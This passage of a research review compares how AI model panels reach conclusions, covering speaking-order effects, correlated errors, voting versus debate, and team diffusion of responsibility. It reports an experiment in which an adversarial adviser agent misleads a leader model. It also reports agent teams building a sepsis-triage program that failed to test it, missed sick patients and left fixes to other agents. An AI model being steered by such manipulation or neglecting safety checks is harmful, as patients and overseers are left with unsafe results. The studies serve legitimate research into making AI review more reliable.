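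Speaking order affected accuracy much less than it affected influence. A shift of 21 percentage points on 45% of the questions changed the winning side on roughly 9% of all questions, but accuracy changed by only 2.3 points because on some of those questions both models were wrong, and on others the weaker model was right.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of speaking first. When the stronger model spoke last, it responded to two copies of the weaker model, the second of which had already read the first one's answer. The stronger model therefore probably faced a majority against it as well as an earlier answer. Putting it in the middle would have helped separate these two influences.

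Speaking order had less effect on the stronger model's influence when the models differed more in ability. On average, the stronger model was 21 points more accurate than the weaker one when each answered alone, and moving it from last to first raised its influence by 21 points. The researchers estimated that this increase would be about 17 points if the accuracy gap were 31 points, and about 25 if the gap were 11. They found no such pattern for the group's accuracy.

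Xu and colleagues then kept the stronger model last and varied how agreeable the models were by describing a personality in their prompts.

| Change to the prompt | How often the stronger model prevailed | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model less agreeable | +9.6 points | +1.6 points |
| Stronger model more agreeable | −11.1 points | −5.1 points |
| Weaker models less agreeable | −4.8 points | −2.4 points |
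| Weaker models more agreeable | +3.8 points | No change |

Making the stronger model less agreeable recovered a little under half of the influence it lost by speaking last, and about 70% of the lost accuracy. Making the weaker models more agreeable as well gave the stronger model still more influence but slightly lowered the group's accuracy, from 68.1% to 67.2%, apparently because the weaker models gave way too easily and the group lost some of what they could contribute. Prompts that made models more or less outgoing changed the length of their answers but had no consistent effect on influence.

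The experiment did not use the newest or most capable models. The stronger model was always Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, so the ten pairings are less varied than they might seem. The weaker models included GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout. The questions also had definite answers. In a release decision, the first answer may have more influence on how the discussion is framed, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

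### Where order matters less

Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, also found that the first adviser to speak had the most influence. GPT-4o mini led a team that had to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe. One AI adviser tried to help, while another promoted a wrong formula. The leader's prompt included a warning about misleading advice, but the leader still adopted the wrong answer in 30% of runs when the misleading adviser spoke first. It never did so when the helpful adviser spoke first.

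The advisers' labels also affected how often the leader was misled. With two misleading advisers and one helpful one, and a misleading adviser speaking first, the leader adopted the wrong answer in 27% of runs when the advisers were numbered. This rose to 77% when they had no labels and the leader couldn't tell who had said what. Names and expert titles also made the leader easier to mislead than numbers did. Like the codenames in IDEA, numbers hide status but still let a reader follow each adviser through the discussion.

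Wiesmeier and colleagues recommend letting a trusted adviser speak first, but for a company, working out which adviser to trust is most of the problem. A better model may also help. In the same task, GPT-4o and o3-mini never adopted the wrong answer, although GPT-4o got the right answer only 62% of the time.

In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test in which AI assistants arrange meetings for people with private calendars, speaking first brought no measurable advantage. Each assistant tried to avoid moving its own user's existing commitments. If first speakers could impose times that suited their users, those users should have faced less disruption, but the average disruption score was almost the same for first speakers (1.84) and later ones (1.86). First speakers did reveal more about their users' calendars.

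The cost measure covers only the speaker's own user, so it doesn't show how often the group adopted the first proposal. The task also limits the advantage of speaking first, because a time that clashes with another assistant's fixed commitment won't work no matter when it's proposed. Review groups rarely have such a clear test of whether a proposal is acceptable.

The opening speaker's influence faded over the course of political debates between AI models. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, gave three models the roles of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, and tried all six speaking orders. In the early rounds, all three tended to express more right-wing views when the Republican spoke first and more left-wing views when the Democrat did. By the closing statements after ten rounds, views tended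 to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral model had opened.

More rounds might not have the same effect in other debates. In a pilot study by Xu and colleagues, agreement and accuracy had mostly stopped changing by the fourth round. Their models were trying to answer a question and could drop a wrong answer, whereas the political models had roles that kept returning them to particular views.

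### How the last answer can also have more influence

In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), ten copies of a model answered a question separately, then each read a list of all the answers and revised its own. Answers near the end of the list had more influence, which looks like the opposite of a first-speaker effect. When the researchers put the correct answers last, accuracy on logic problems rose from 70.4% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 87.2% to 90.4% for GPT-4o mini.

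A company can't use this method to improve its decisions, because it would need to know which answers were correct. But the results show how much an AI's conclusion can depend on the order in which somebody pastes in other people's views. Wrong answers also had more influence when they came last. On a few selected questions, placing 20 wrong answers after 40 right ones changed the result about half the time.

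All the answers existed before any copy read the list, so this is an effect of reading order, not of early answers changing later ones. In a sequential debate, an early answer can shape the later ones, and that influence can outweigh any advantage of coming last.

Suppose model A's private estimate of a risk is 5%, while B's and C's are both 20%. In a sequential debate, B moves halfway towards A's estimate and answers 12.5%. C then gives A's answer a weight of 20%, B's answer 40% and its own private estimate 40%, so it answers 14%. Although C gives the later answer twice the weight of the earlier one, A's private estimate accounts for 40% of C's answer and B's for only 20%, because half of B's answer came from A.

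| | A says | B says | C says | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model answers alone | 5% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Sequential debate | 5% | 12.5% | 14% | 10.5% |

If B had answered alone before C read anything, C would have said 17% with the same weights. The preference for later statements would then have favoured B, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

A company can deal with both effects by collecting first answers separately and then shuffling their order for each reader. Shuffling stops any one answer from always having the best position, but it doesn't make the answers better. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between random and fixed orders.

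### Errors that models share from the start

Models can make the same mistake without reading each other's answers, because they learned from similar data by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average; random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%.

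Using models from different developers seems to reduce shared errors only a little. After statistical adjustment, two models from the same developer shared wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different developers. Accuracy made a bigger difference. By the same estimates, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

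Some of these shared errors may come from the test questions rather than the models. Better models get the easy questions right, so a larger share of their remaining errors will be on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, all the models that give the right answer will be marked wrong and will seem to share an error.

Voting corrects fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak support for the paper's interpretation that the group collectively knows the answer. If each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include the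 right answer 98.7% of the time.

The effective-number formula needs the correlation between errors, which is different from how often models share a wrong answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured it for forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77. Putting this into the formula gives:

Effective number of judges = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

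Three models from three companies counted as little more than one independent judge. The paper reports that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three people would count as 2.1 independent judges.

The comparison with people is rough, because forecasting errors depend on luck as well as skill. If an event with a true probability of 30% happens, everyone who said 30% is off by 70 points, even if they used separate evidence. Part of the 0.77 therefore comes from events that nobody could have predicted, and neither averaging nor using more varied models would remove that part.

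Kohli tried to combine the judges' answers better by giving more accurate judges more weight and by using statistical estimates of each judge's error rates. These methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through correlated errors, even when using the correct answers. Changing the prompts or asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference to the effective number.

In two further tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a company would have needed the answer key to identify that judge. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate in the main test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of the others.

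### Copies of one model

Separate runs of one model differ only by chance. If the company turns off the randomness in how the model chooses its words, the runs will give almost identical answers, and extra runs add almost nothing. With randomness on, a vote across runs can remove occasional slips, such as an arithmetic mistake in one run, but not a misconception that appears in most of them.

Removing slips can still be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on three kinds of problem and found that a vote among several answers from the same model was right 8.2 percentage points more often, on average, than a single answer. The models were mostly small, and stronger models may make fewer slips for a vote to correct.

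Closely related models can also give very similar answers. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one of them built to handle images as well as text, gave the same wrong answer in 97% of cases where both were wrong. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that changing the prompt or the amount of randomness did not stop one model's outputs from being alike.

### Debate against a simple vote

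The same tests by Zhang and colleagues allow a comparison between voting and debate. In the debates, ten copies of a model answered separately, read each other's answers and revised their own once. These are the averages across the nine models:

| Type of problem | One answer | Separate answers and a vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 62.5% | 75.0% | 74.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 52.7% | 58.2% | 59.0% |
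| Mathematics | 67.6% | 74.2% | 73.4% |

Most of the improvement came from asking several times, and reading the other answers added nothing on average. Debate did better than voting in 14 of the 27 combinations and worse in 13. The results differed greatly between models. On logic problems, debate was 10 points better than voting for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 points worse for a small DeepSeek model. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Smit and colleagues in which debate did not consistently beat voting, although adjusting the settings helped some versions of debate.

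Debate looks better when the members differ in ability. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the weaker model was right 41% of the time alone and the stronger one 62%. If the models had voted without debating, two copies of the weaker one would nearly always have outvoted the stronger one, and the panel would have been right only about 41% of the time. Giving the stronger model enough weight to win every vote, as one might for a more accurate senior judge, would have raised this to 62%. Debate reached 66% even in the worse speaking order.

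But the stronger model answered four times in the debate and only once alone, so some of the extra accuracy may come from having more chances to think. A fairer comparison would let the stronger model answer four times alone and tell it to check its work. Science and algebra questions also suit debate because a model can often recognise a correct argument when it reads one, whereas nobody can check an estimate of a system's risk that way.

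Models that receive the same documents also have no private facts to share, and sharing such facts is the main reason people hold discussions. The models' debate can only bring out different ways of reasoning about the same evidence. Debate might be more useful if one model had read the test reports, another the incident records and a third the security review, but none of these experiments tested that.

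As with people, a company can use both methods by saving the models' separate answers, running a debate that starts from them, and keeping both results.

### Why teams of AI agents missed safety problems

AI models working as a team can also fail because none of them takes responsibility for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every team member was a copy of the same Claude model.

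In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's.

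Better models did not consistently have larger or smaller gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower than the single agent, the smallest gap of the five models tested.

The researchers tried several ways to make the teams safer. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. It worked better to make a programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, or to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

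Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents in a group each do less to prevent a harm than they would alone. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it missed sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it, and some treated the fix as another agent's job. To check this explanation, the researchers estimated how much of each improvement remained after allowing for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

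| Sepsis task, compared with an ordinary team | Gain in safety score | Gain left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +3.9 points |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 points (could be chance) | +3.2 points |
| Team with safety lead | +26.4 points | +6.4 points |
| Team with safety document | +15.2 points | +14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 points | +12.0 points |

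Most of the advantage of a single agent or a safety lead disappears in the last column, as we would expect if they help by getting somebody to test and fix the program. The document seems to work differently. It probably made the programmers more cautious in their own parts of the work, but it did not lead to more testing.

This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between types of team because the researchers did not randomly assign teams to test their programs. The Claude model that judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested, noticed or fixed anything was also given each program's performance. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly on the news task. All the models came from one developer, so teams of other models may behave differently.

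A higher safety score is not always a better decision, either. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, at a cost of $4,000 each. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore used the single agent's choice as their standard, assuming that it shows how a fully informed, well-intentioned decision-maker would balance safety and cost.

A panel that reviews an AI system could have the same problem if the company asks one model about malware, another about safeguards and a third about monitoring. Each might answer its question well while all three miss a danger that arises only when a weak safeguard is combined with slow monitoring. At least one adviser should therefore see all the evidence, be told explicitly to assess the system as a whole, and answer before reading the others' conclusions.
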